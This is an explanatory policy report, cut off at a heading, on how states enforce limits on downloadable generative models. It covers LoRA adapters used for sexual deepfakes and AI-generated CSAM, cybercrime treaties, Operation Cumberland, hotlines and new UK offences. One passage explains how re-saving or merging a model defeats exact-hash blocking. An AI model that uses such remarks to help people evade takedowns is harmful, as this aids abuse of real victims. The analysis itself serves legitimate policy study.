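# Enforcing National Limits on Downloadable Generative AI Models Across Borders

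## Models as files, and why their location matters to the law

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from a large collection of examples. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and let customers use them through a website or an app. Others publish the model as a file that anyone can copy and run at home. Many governments now limit what people may make with generative models. The law has gone furthest on sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which in many countries includes realistic computer-generated images. These limits are national, but a downloadable model can be stored on a computer anywhere. A state that wants to limit a model may have no authority over the person who holds the file, the website that supplied it or the company that made it.

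### Base models, fine-tuned versions and adapters

A, published model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets their values, and anyone who has them can run the model with freely available software and without anyone's permission. A base model is a general model that others then specialise. The files can be very large. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which the company never released for download, has 175 billion weights, and *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) puts its size at 350 gigabytes.

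Fine-tuning continues the training of a base model on a smaller set of examples, to give it a new subject, style or behaviour. In 2022 the Swiss researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, a downloadable language model, on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board on the site 4chan. Gorwa and Veale (2023) report in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that the new model, which Kilcher named GPT-4chan, answered harmless prompts with racial slurs and conspiracy theories. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight, so the result is a second file as large as the first.

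Hu and colleagues, then at Microsoft, found a way to store only the change that a new task requires in a model's weights. The weights sit in rectangular tables, or matrices, and each matrix turns one list of numbers into another. The researchers guessed that the change has a structure simple enough for the product of two thin matrices to approximate it. They therefore froze the original matrix W and trained only the thin ones, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The trainer picks r, called the rank, and keeps it small. The product BA is as large as W, but the file needs to hold only B and A, which together contain r × (d + k) numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the same formula.

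For a matrix of 3,072 by 3,072 and a rank of 16, the arithmetic is:

- full matrix: 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 numbers
- adapter: 16 × (3,072 + 3,072) = 98,304 numbers, or about 1 per cent

The file gets smaller as the rank falls, and also if the trainer adapts only some of the matrices. Hu and colleagues used a rank of 4 and adapted only two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, which cut the file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred specialised versions would then take up about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. In their language tests, models using the small files did about as well as fully fine-tuned ones, or better.

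The method is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, and the small file is commonly called an adapter, although Hu and colleagues reserved that word for an older technique. They tested LoRA on language models but noted that it should also suit other neural networks, and makers of image models adopted it. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing public stock of ready-made adapters, citing Civitai and Hugging Face as examples.

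An adapter does nothing without the base model it was made for, so in principle a state could restrict either one. But both are awkward to regulate, because the adapter is small enough to send in a message and the base model is a general tool with many lawful uses. The adapter also doesn't have to stay a separate file, since its owner can add BA to W once and save the sum as a complete model.

### One adapter from training to sale

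Suppose a man in Spain wants an image model to draw a particular British actress. He downloads a base model, collects photographs of her and trains an adapter. If he rents computers for this, a cloud company acts as an intermediary. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, sells a service that trains a model on any dataset the customer uploads and requires no programming. If he uses his own graphics card, which is often enough for an adapter, no intermediary is involved once he has the base model.

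He then uploads the adapter to a model host, a site where users post models for others to download. Gorwa and Veale listed eleven such services in November 2023. They placed nine in the United States (one of these, Hugging Face, was also placed in France) and one in Hong Kong, and could not assign a country to the last, a peer-to-peer system. Some hosts are general, while others, such as Civitai, specialise in image models. Civitai also had a system of "bounties", rewards that users offered for models made to order.

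A buyer in Britain has to find the file before he can use it, and the intermediaries at this step are the host's own catalogue and general search engines. Hugging Face researchers quoted by Gorwa and Veale recalled that in the early days models "were just posted anywhere" and were hard to find. The download then passes through the host again and through the buyer's internet provider.

A model can run on a service's computers or on the buyer's own. Eight of the eleven services also ran models for their visitors, and a company that does so can see requests and refuse them. Nobody can refuse a request when the model runs on the buyer's computer.

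The last step is the sale of access. Most people who want a fake nude will never install a model, so someone else runs one behind a website where customers upload a photo and pay by the picture. Such a site, known as a nudification tool, depends on more outside services than any hobbyist does. It needs a web host, a domain name, a way to take payment, and usually advertising or a place in an app store. Intermediaries are therefore involved mainly in the publication of a model and its commercial use, while private use, the step between them, may involve none.

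### The power to make rules and the power to enforce them

The Spanish trainer, the American host and the British buyer live under different laws, and several of those laws may cover the same picture. International law allows this overlap. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* distinguishes a state's jurisdiction to prescribe (its authority to make law for people and conduct) from its courts' authority to apply the law and its jurisdiction to enforce (its authority to compel obedience). To prescribe, a state needs only a genuine connection with what it regulates, such as a substantial effect on its territory or the nationality of the person who acts. Britain could forbid the Spaniard's adapter because of its effect on a woman in Britain, and Spain could forbid it because he lives there. Customary international law has no rule about which of them should give way.

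A state's power to enforce its laws mostly ends at its border. It may not send police to search a server room or make an arrest in another state without permission, which usually comes from a treaty. The other state will commonly help only if the conduct is also a crime under its own law, a condition known as dual criminality. *Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007) gives the example of Onel de Guzman, who released the "Love Bug" virus from the Philippines in 2000 and caused billions of dollars in damage worldwide. He escaped prosecution because the Philippines had no computer-crime law that would have allowed his extradition.

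De Guzman may never have thought about the gap he benefited from, but other people look for one. Froomkin (1996), in *The Internet As A Source Of Regulatory Arbitrage*, described how people could use the internet to escape domestic rules by arranging their communications and transactions under foreign ones. For AI models, jurisdictional arbitrage means placing an activity, a file or a company in the country whose law, or lack of enforcement, suits it best. Froomkin expected the practice to do more good than harm, because it would weaken censorship more than it weakened legitimate regulation. He was thinking mainly of speech, privacy and securities law, and the balance may not be the same for sexual deepfakes.

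### Two positions from the early internet

Lawyers argued over these problems long before anyone could download an image model. Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, argued that territorial law fits the internet badly. An internet address does not necessarily show where a machine is. A message costs the same to send across the street or across the world, and too many messages cross each border for officials to inspect. A determined user can disguise which country he is connecting from. They also questioned the legitimacy of applying territorial law online. If Minnesota may regulate a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans can open it, then Singapore or Iraq may regulate American sites on the same ground. They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place whose users and operators would make their own rules. States would defer to those rules much as they defer to the internal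 rules of churches and clubs.

Johnson and Post, however, held that states should defer only if the rules of the online world respect the "vital interests of others who never visit this new space". A woman whose face a stranger puts into a pornographic image is such an outsider, so their case for self-government does not cover this use of AI models. Their claim that control is impractical does not depend on that case and needs a separate answer.

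Goldsmith (1998) argued in *The Internet and the Abiding Significance of Territorial Sovereignty* that a law's enforceable scope is what matters, and that a state can enforce its laws against any person or property on its own soil. If the foreign source of a harm has no staff or assets there, the state can still act against local users, internet providers and equipment. Some evasion will continue, but "regulation need not be perfect to be effective", as long as it makes the activity difficult or expensive enough.

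*Who Controls the Internet?* (Goldsmith and Wu, 2006) develops the argument through cases. In 2000 a French judge ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi goods on its American site. Yahoo objected that it could not identify French users, but it had property in France that the court could seize, and it withdrew the auctions. The opposite case was Sealand, an abandoned concrete tower in the North Sea whose occupants offered it as a haven for data beyond any government's reach. The venture failed, in part because companies based there still needed suppliers, who were subject to governments elsewhere and would not cooperate.

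Reviewers accepted the book's main point but questioned how far it went. Movius (2007), in *Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, Who Controls the Internet?*, observed that Yahoo had removed the goods for everyone, including Americans, so the strictest law prevailed worldwide. She also thought the book was too quick to dismiss people who get around controls. Kerr noticed that many of its examples involved large companies, which are easy to find and have money to lose, and he countered with a list of nine failures. Online gambling, then illegal in every American state, was taking in about $6 billion a year from Americans. When Greg Ross of *American Scientist Online* asked Goldsmith about virus writing and password theft, Goldsmith conceded that these were hard for any institution to stop worldwide.

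Goldsmith and Wu's argument has held up better where companies are concerned. *Infrastructural power* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) describes states increasingly asserting themselves through "points of control" in the internet's physical and technical equipment. Kerr's reservation still matters for AI models because their users include both groups he distinguished: a general public that a modest obstacle will deter, and a dedicated few who will look for a way round it.

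### Why nobody can recall a released file

Yahoo's auctions could reach French users only while Yahoo kept them online. Once someone has downloaded a model, it runs without a connection to the developer or the host, and neither can switch it off. A host that deletes a model removes only its own copy. Every other copy still works, and people can make more from any of them. A developer can correct a model on its own servers or close a customer's account within hours, but after publishing a model it can only release a better version and hope that people switch to it.

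In the case of GPT-4chan, Kilcher put the model on Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click. Three days later the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that made it easy to try. Staff later blocked access altogether, which stopped further downloads from the page but did not affect the copies people had already made.

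A state can still punish people who hold or use a forbidden model on its territory, if it can find them, and it can make new copies harder to get. The burden that Goldsmith wanted to increase falls mostly on people who do not have the file yet. That group may be larger than it sounds, because an adapter works only with the base model it was made for or a closely related one. Hobbyists who move to a newer base model need new adapters, and most will go back to the hosts to find them.

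### Four questions about a chokepoint

Goldsmith and Wu's approach directs a state towards chokepoints: services that many users depend on and few firms supply, so that a rule applied there affects the whole activity. Gorwa and Veale thought in 2023 that Hugging Face could become one for AI policy. Kerr had proposed four factors for predicting when law works online: whom it regulates, how much compliance it needs, who is ahead in the technical contest, and what enforcement costs. For judging a particular chokepoint, a slightly different set is more useful:

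1. Who controls it, and under whose law?
2. Which step does it stop?
3. How fast do substitutes appear?
4. What do lawful users lose?

Control comes first because a state without power over the firm can only make requests. Goldsmith writes in *Yahoo! Brought To Earth* that a country can enforce its rules only against companies with assets in its territory. Nine of the eleven hosts are in the United States, so most governments that want a model removed are asking an American company, and their leverage depends on whether that company has offices, bank accounts or customers they can reach.

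The step at which enforcement happens matters because each chokepoint covers only part of how an adapter is made, shared and used. A payment company that drops a nudification site stops the sale of pictures there but does not affect the model behind the site. A host that removes an adapter makes it harder to find, but people who already have a copy can still use it.

How long an enforcement success lasts depends on how quickly substitutes appear. The record industry won its case against Napster, a music-sharing service that relied on a central directory, and later beat Grokster in the Supreme Court, yet Kerr found file-sharing still very common in 2007. He concluded that a law's success online can be measured only in the near term. Replacement times also vary by type of service, since a website can reopen at a new address within days, while a worldwide card network takes decades to build.

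The loss to lawful users is the hardest to measure because it often falls in other countries. In the 1990s, Germany threatened to prosecute the online service CompuServe over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. Goldsmith recounts that CompuServe blocked the groups and, because of how its system then worked, also cut off customers in places where they were legal. Blocking a model can also affect people who use the same file for a different purpose. When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, one user objected that "a model is a tool", and Gorwa and Veale accept that such a tool could be used for research into detecting toxic speech as well as for harassment campaigns.

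## Cybercrime treaties and takedown hotlines

The man who wrote the Love Bug went free because the Philippines had not outlawed what he did. Countries can close such gaps by agreeing to criminalise the same acts and to help one another investigate them. The main such agreement is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention. The Council is a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, and countries outside Europe may join the convention. Its *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2026, including the United States, Britain and Australia but not China or Russia.

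Alongside the police, a network of hotlines asks hosting companies to take down CSAM, usually without a court order. Both systems developed around images and do not easily accommodate a model file that generates them.

### What the Budapest Convention makes criminal

The convention's definition of "computer data" includes programs, so it covers model files. This matters for the police powers described below, but it does not make a model illegal. That depends on the offences the convention requires each party to write into its own law.

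Article 6, on misuse of devices, comes closest to a rule about tools. It obliges parties to punish anyone who makes, sells or distributes a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" certain offences, if that person intends someone to use it that way. An adapter would fit this wording well, since its maker has adapted a general model to a narrow purpose. But the article applies only to tools for the offences in Articles 2 to 5, which cover breaking into computers, intercepting private transmissions, damaging data and disrupting systems. Someone who distributes a language model fine-tuned to write break-in tools might therefore commit the Article 6 offence, but someone who distributes a model built to produce CSAM does not, because CSAM falls under Article 9. Even for hacking tools the obligation is weak, because a party may opt out of everything in Article 6 except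 the supply of passwords and access codes.

Article 9 requires parties to punish people who produce CSAM in order to distribute it online, and people who offer, distribute, obtain or possess it. It covers images of a real minor, images of a person who appears to be a minor, and "realistic images representing a minor". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the official commentary on the treaty, includes pictures "generated entirely by the computer" in the last group, so the article covered the output of image generators about twenty years before the public could use them.

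A party may also decline to punish obtaining or possessing the images, and it may leave out the two categories that need not involve a real child. A party that used all these reservations would have to punish only the production and distribution of images of real minors. The United States, where most of the hosts are, accepted the two categories only as far as its Constitution allows.

A model file probably does not itself count as CSAM under Article 9, though a prosecutor could argue that it does. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, a visual depiction includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", which could be read to cover weights trained to draw abuse. But the drafters probably meant an ordinary picture in digital form, which a computer turns into the same image every time. A model contains no particular picture until someone gives it a prompt, and the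 same weights can then produce any number of different ones. The prosecutor's argument would be stronger for a model that had memorised illegal pictures from its training set and could reproduce them.

Article 11, which makes it an offence to aid or abet the crimes in Articles 2 to 10, is a more promising basis for prosecuting the uploader. Someone who publishes an adapter so that others can make and share CSAM is helping them commit an Article 9 offence. Prosecutors would have to show that the uploader intended this. The commentary also describes the offence as helping someone who actually commits the crime, so they would need to find a user as well as the uploader. Many adapter pages also display sample pictures. If these are themselves illegal, the uploader has distributed CSAM, and prosecutors have little need to establish whether the adapter file is illegal too.

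The website that hosts the adapter is unlikely to be liable under the convention, because a host without criminal intent commits no offence under Article 9 or Article 11. According to the commentary, a host also has no duty to monitor what its users upload. National law may be stricter, but the convention does not require it to be.

The Budapest Convention's offences do not include sexual deepfakes of adults. If the Spaniard in the earlier example uploads his adapter of the British actress, the convention does not require Spain or the United States to treat the upload as a crime, or Britain to punish the buyer who uses it.

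### Police powers over stored data

Article 14 extends the convention's investigative powers beyond its own list of crimes to any offence committed with a computer and to electronic evidence of any offence. If Britain has criminalised a particular use of an adapter, its police can use these powers even though the convention does not list that offence.

Online evidence can disappear within days, because companies delete logs and users close accounts. Under Article 16, the police must be able to issue a renewable order requiring someone to keep specified data for up to ninety days. Article 17 lets them quickly find out which service providers carried a message, so that they can send the next order to the right company. Article 18 then lets them demand data held by anyone on their territory. They can also demand customers' names, addresses and payment details from any service provider that offers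 its services there. A model host in California that serves Spanish users arguably falls within this last rule, but a Spanish court might not be able to make it obey.

Article 19, on search and seizure, contains the convention's only mention of removing data. It requires states to give police who search a computer on their own territory the power to copy what they find and to "render inaccessible or remove" it. A state can therefore delete an illegal adapter hosted on its territory during a criminal investigation. But the article does not oblige police to use this power for a foreign government, and it gives nobody the right to delete a file on a server abroad.

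### One uploader and three countries

Suppose police in country A want to find the person who uploaded an adapter for making CSAM. The file is on a website in country B, and the uploader lives in country C. All three countries have joined the Budapest Convention, and A has made it a crime to supply such adapters.

Article 22 requires each party to claim jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory, and normally over offences its nationals commit abroad if the act is also a crime there. C can claim jurisdiction because the man was at his keyboard there, and B probably can because the server is there. A has a weaker claim because the article does not list harmful effects as a ground, though it does allow a state to exercise other jurisdiction under its own law. If several states want to prosecute, they must consult where appropriate, but the convention has no rule for choosing between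 them.

Country A now needs help from both of the other countries, and whether it gets that help depends largely on dual criminality, meaning that the conduct is also a crime there. The convention lets states keep this condition where their own law or other treaties contain it, but does not impose it generally.

| What A does | Article | Does dual criminality matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the adapter and saves its public page | 32 | No, because A needs nobody's permission |
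| Asks B, through a contact point open day and night, to preserve the account's logs | 29 and 35 | Usually not |
| Learns from B which provider in C carried the upload | 30 | Not a permitted ground for refusal |
| Asks B for the logs and the account holder's details | 31 | Yes, if B's law requires it |
| Asks C to identify the man and search his home | 31 | Yes, if C's law requires it |
| Asks C to extradite him | 24 | Yes, and both laws must allow at least a year in prison |

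The early steps are designed to be easy. Under Article 32, police may look at public data anywhere in the world, and they may obtain private data from abroad if a person with lawful authority to disclose it agrees. Article 35 requires every party to staff a contact point around the clock, so countries can request data preservation at any hour. The data must then be preserved for at least sixty days while the requesting country prepares a formal request.

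Difficulties can arise when A asks B to hand something over. Article 25 requires states to compare the conduct, regardless of the offence's name or category. If the uploader would be punishable in B for assisting the production of CSAM, it does not matter that the crime has a different name in A's law. But B may refuse if it punishes only the possession and distribution of pictures and A cannot show that the adapter's maker helped anyone commit those crimes. B may even refuse to preserve the logs if it has reserved that right for offences outside the treaty and expects to reject a later request to disclose them.

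C can block the case in the same way. The treaty provides one safeguard for the offences it covers. If C refuses to extradite a man because he is its citizen, it must submit the case to its own prosecutors if A asks. This applies to supplying an adapter only if doing so amounts to one of those offences.

Even if the police in C arrest the uploader, the adapter is still on the website in B. A could ask B to seize it under Article 31, and B's police might then use their power to remove it. But that article concerns data that A wants for an investigation, and A may already have a complete copy from the public page. The convention helps states obtain evidence and suspects, but it creates no duty to take the file down. In June 2026 the committees that oversee the Budapest Convention and the Lanzarote Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on sexual offences against children, met jointly to discuss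 AI-generated CSAM. Their factsheet, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Exploitation and Sexual Abuse Material* (Council of Europe, 2026), lists the removal of such material among the measures that states can strengthen. It covers images and does not mention the models that make them.

### Operation Cumberland

Police have used this kind of cooperation against AI-generated material at least once on a large scale. In November 2024 Danish officers arrested a man whom they suspected of running a website that distributed AI-generated CSAM. They then traced its users abroad with the help of Europol, the European Union's police agency. On 26 February 2025 forces in several countries made simultaneous arrests under the name Operation Cumberland. The Record's *Global crackdown on AI-generated child sexual abuse material leads to 25 arrests* gives the results that Europol announced:

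- 273 suspects identified
- 25 people arrested
- 33 houses searched
- 173 electronic devices seized
- 19 countries involved, including Denmark

About one in eleven suspects had been arrested by then, and Europol expected more arrests in the following weeks. Two of the 25 people arrested were Australians, aged 31 and 38, whom police charged in Queensland and New South Wales, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Operation Cumberland* (2025).

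Payments helped to identify at least one suspect. The Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others* reports that police in Banja Luka, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, arrested a man after a tip from Europol. The website took subscriptions through PayPal, so customers left account and transaction records with a large company subject to court orders. A hobbyist who downloads a free adapter and runs it at home leaves far fewer records.

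The Council of Europe presents the operation as an example of the Budapest Convention at work, and links the PayPal records to Article 18 and the searches to Article 19. It seems to have inferred some of this from the kind of evidence the police obtained, since it writes that the searches "indicate" the use of one power and that another was "potentially" involved. The treaty was not the only basis for cooperation, since New Zealand took part in February 2025 but did not accede to the convention until that August.

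Europol said that a lack of national legislation had made the case "exceptionally challenging for investigators" (BBC, *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse*). Riehle (2025), in *Hit against AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, makes the same point and adds that realistic fakes make it harder for the police to identify real victims. The Council of Europe's *Joint statement on AI-generated or altered child sexual exploitation or sexual abuse* (2026), which two committees adopted sixteen months later, seems at first to conflict with this, because the committees consider that existing treaties already cover AI-generated CSAM, including pictures of children who do not exist.

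Both can be right, because a treaty sets out which laws governments should pass, but the police have to work with the laws their parliaments have passed, and some states have used their right to exclude images without a real child. The committees evidently saw this problem, as the Council of Europe's *Creating, altering and distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse material is criminalised* records that they encouraged states to review any reservations that limit prosecution.

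The published figures cover people, houses and devices, but not models. Seizing 173 devices does not remove any copies of a model stored elsewhere. The arrests may still have deterred some people, particularly those who had assumed that nobody would investigate pictures of imaginary children.

### Direct requests to companies: the Second Additional Protocol

In the example, A had to go through the government of B to learn who owned an account with a private company. Such a formal request can take months. Under the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, adopted in 2021, police in one country could directly ask a service provider in another who a subscriber is. They could also ask the company that registered a domain name who owns it. This would be useful against nudification websites, whose operators often hide behind a domain name. Digital Policy Alert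 notes that both tools become available only after a state has ratified and implemented the protocol.

Few states have done so. Twenty-two signed on the first day, in May 2022, and by the autumn of 2026, 52 had. But only Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica had ratified the protocol, one short of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force. Britain and the United States had signed without ratifying. Costa Rica ratified in April 2026, according to CADE's *Costa Rica ratifies Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*.

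The European Union moved faster among its own members. Its regulation on electronic evidence lets authorities in one member state order data directly from a provider in another. The regulation began to apply in August 2026, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *Σε ισχύ ο κανονισμός ΕΕ για ηλεκτρονικά αποδεικτικά στοιχεία σε ποινικές έρευνες* (2026).

Either instrument would considerably shorten the search for an uploader but would not help remove the file, because both concern information about users and evidence for a prosecution.

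### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia never joined the Budapest Convention and pressed for a different treaty at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and 72 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It includes a CSAM offence in Article 14 and, unlike the Budapest Convention, an article on sharing intimate images without the consent of the person shown. TechCentral.ie's *UN member states sign cybercrime agreement despite industry, activist opposition* (2025) describes the convention as the first treaty to make such sharing a crime worldwide.

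The text is less useful against generative models than it sounds on both subjects. Article 14 allows a state to limit the CSAM offence to material that shows an existing person, which would exclude a wholly invented child. This option was a compromise; according to *New UN Cyber Crime Treaty May Favor Sexual Rights for Kids*, by C-Fam, a conservative group that opposed the change, the United States and the European Union wanted prosecution to be optional where no real child appears. FAFCE (2024), a federation of Catholic family associations, objected that the result "leaves the door open" to AI in the making of abusive content. The objection is reasonable, although a state that joins both treaties is still bound by whatever it accepted under the Budapest Convention.

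Article 16 of the UN convention defines intimate images as visual recordings of something that was private at the time of the recording. A leaked bedroom video fits this definition, but a prosecutor would have to stretch it to include a deepfake, which shows an event that never happened. Article 11, on tools, copies Budapest's approach and covers only programs made for hacking and similar offences. These provisions offer very little help to a woman whose face is in an adapter.

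The convention is also far from taking effect. It enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. On 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatures and three ratifications, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The United States had not signed, which seriously limits the treaty's use for anyone who wants help with a model host. Russia planned to submit the treaty to its parliament by the end of the year, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

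Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam are the three states that have ratified the convention. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* reproduces their reservations. Qatar's excludes Articles 14, 15 and 16, the three articles on sexual offences, which it considers contrary to Islamic law, its legislation and its social values. Article 15 concerns the grooming of children. Vietnam declared that it would apply the convention through its own law and on the basis of reciprocity. The treaty could still gain practical weight if large states ratify it. India, Indonesia and the Netherlands signed in September 2026, according to the same database.

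Critics worry more about how governments will use the treaty's powers than about deepfakes. In *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, Anjum and Abdalla (2026) point out that the treaty will affect criminal law, surveillance and access to private data, while states still disagree about how far outside organisations may take part in reviewing it. Some governments already want to add to the treaty through a supplementary protocol, and a meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate one. China has proposed an offence of intentionally spreading false information with AI. Its proposal would also make advertising, technical and payment companies potentially liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, extremism and, under a general clause, other harmful acts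 committed with computers.

The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint in adding offences. Britain first wants to establish whether the convention is insufficient and whether other treaties leave a real gap. Anjum and Abdalla broadly agree, and argue that using AI does not turn an act into a new kind of crime. This seems right for the pictures a model produces. Supplying a tool made to produce CSAM is different, because both treaties punish the supply of hacking tools but neither has an equivalent offence for CSAM tools. A narrow offence of that kind could pass Britain's test. The Chinese and Russian drafts are so much broader that a government might reasonably prefer to leave the gap than adopt them.

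### How hotlines get pictures taken down

Treaties are slow partly because they involve courts and ministries. The system that removes most CSAM from ordinary websites relies on notices. INHOPE is an association of hotlines in about fifty countries that take reports from the public. Its British member, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity founded in 1996, also searches for material itself.

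When someone in Britain reports a web page to the IWF, an analyst decides whether it is illegal under British law and then traces the server. If the server is in the Netherlands, she sends the report through INHOPE's shared database to the Dutch hotline, where another analyst checks the page against Dutch law. That hotline tells the police and asks the hosting company to remove the material. The company usually complies because it does not want to host CSAM, and because in many countries ignoring a notice would mean losing its safe harbour, the rule that protects it from liability for its users' files.

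Each hotline deals only with companies in its own country, so nobody in this chain exercises power abroad. The system works because almost every country has outlawed photographs of child abuse, so the second analyst will nearly always agree with the first. The check in the hosting country is in effect an informal test of dual criminality that takes minutes instead of months.

The agreement is a little weaker for AI-generated pictures. INHOPE, an official observer of the Lanzarote Committee's work, welcomed the joint statement in *Council of EU Committees Affirm* (2026) as an "important clarification" that the two treaties already cover such material. A hotline in a country that has kept its reservations may still lack a legal basis for a notice. Most countries have no legal basis for a notice about a model. Britain's new offences on image generators could allow the IWF to call a model illegal,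 but it would have to persuade a hotline in a country that may have no similar law. That hotline could still ask the host to apply its terms of service, but the host could refuse.

### Hash lists for pictures

People can repost a removed picture on another page, so hotlines turn known illegal pictures into hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file, and share a list of these hashes with companies. A company calculates the hash of each new upload and compares it with the list, so its staff need not see or store the original pictures. The IWF and its American counterpart, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, each maintain such a list.

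There are two kinds of hash. An exact hash such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 256 binary digits. Identical files always have the same hash, but changing one digit in a file changes about half the digits of its hash. Cropping a picture by one pixel therefore produces a very different hash.

A perceptual hash tolerates small changes to a picture because it describes roughly what the picture looks like. The best known is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid. PDQ, which Facebook published in 2019, is easier to explain because its code is public. It shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 by 64 grey squares and measures how strongly each of 256 broad patterns of light and dark appears in it. It then writes a 1 for every pattern stronger than the median and a 0 for the rest. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions where their hashes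 differ. Unrelated pictures differ at about 128 of the 256 positions, as expected by chance, while a resized copy differs from the original at only a few. PDQ's developers suggest treating about 30 differences or fewer as a match.

Either method can recognise only pictures that somebody has already found and listed. This weakness was tolerable when abusers mostly traded the same old photographs. A person with an image model can make new pictures every few seconds, and none is listed until an analyst has seen it, which is one reason to target the model itself.

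### Why hash matching does not carry over to models

A host can take the exact hash of a model it has removed and refuse any upload with the same hash. This takes little effort and catches unaltered copies, but minor changes to the file defeat it. Software that opens a model and saves it again may write a different description at the top of the file or store each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. The model still produces nearly the same images, but its exact hash is different. Merging an adapter into the base model also changes the hash.

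Something like a perceptual hash for weights would have to recognise a model after such changes. Simple rounding is not a great obstacle, because the numbers stay close to the old ones and a program can measure how close. Adapters are harder to match because only the product of an adapter's two matrices affects the model, and many different pairs have the same product, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. A program that compares two adapter files number by number may fail to detect that they do the same thing. It would have to multiply the matrices first and compare the results. That is feasible, but it fails if someone trains a new adapter on the same photographs, because the new file may produce equally illegal pictures without resembling the first.

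Deciding which models belong on a list is also difficult. An analyst can judge a picture by looking at it, but she can't judge a model by reading the numbers in its file. Sometimes the model's name, description or sample pictures make its purpose obvious. If they don't, she has to run it, and if her suspicion is correct, she will have produced CSAM. That may be a crime in a country without an exemption for testers. With a general model, she must also consider what it is for, which she doesn't have to do with a picture. Many models can produce illegal pictures if a user tries hard enough, though most of their makers never intended this.

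There seems to be no public or widely shared list of illegal models like the lists of pictures. The Council of Europe asks governments to work with technology companies on better detection tools, but its factsheet does not propose such a list. Hosts could make a modest start by exchanging exact hashes. Hugging Face and Civitai already display them for files on their sites, so the technical work is small. It would be harder to find a body that may lawfully test a suspected model and whose judgement hosts in other countries would accept.

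## The United Kingdom: new offences and a regulator facing foreign sites

Neither of the cybercrime treaties makes it a crime to supply a tool for producing CSAM. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, creates such an offence, along with a second covering nudification tools. Both offences concern people who make or supply models. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the older Online Safety Act 2023, which puts duties on websites. Most of the small, high-risk services that Ofcom has pursued so far operate from abroad.

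### Two offences aimed at tools

British law already banned AI-generated CSAM, but possessing a model trained to produce it was not an offence. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes offenders who train models on abuse images, or on the likeness of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page linking to models of 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

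Section 72 of the new Act adds an offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 46A, and section 99 adds another as section 66I. This report calls the offences 46A and 66I because the 2003 Act has its own section 72, which deals with offences abroad and applies to both.

| | Section 46A | Section 66I |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the tool | Creating CSAM, including some drawings and other images that do not look like photographs | Creating fake intimate images of adults |
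| Forbidden acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply |
| Test | Somebody made or adapted the tool for that use | A reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied it for that use |
| Main defence | The defendant did not know what the tool was and had no cause to suspect (possession and supply only) | The defendant took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
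| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
| Territory | England and Wales, with matching offences in Scotland and Northern Ireland | England and Wales |

Both sections apply to a "thing", which includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. The definition covers a complete model, an adapter and a website that runs either.

Section 66I has been in force since 29 June 2026, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on it in October. Section 46A needs a separate commencement date, and the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked it as "prospective" on 25 August. Until it takes effect, police can charge someone for the abuse images on their computer but not for the model that produced them.

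The government deliberately left a possession offence out of 66I. In the *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the two ministers explained that the government was targeting the people and companies who design and profit from nudification tools, rather than users. Users commit separate offences if they create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent or request one. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought both offences into force on 6 February. A person may therefore keep a nudification model on their computer, but commits a crime by using it on a colleague's photograph without consent.

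### What the wording covers

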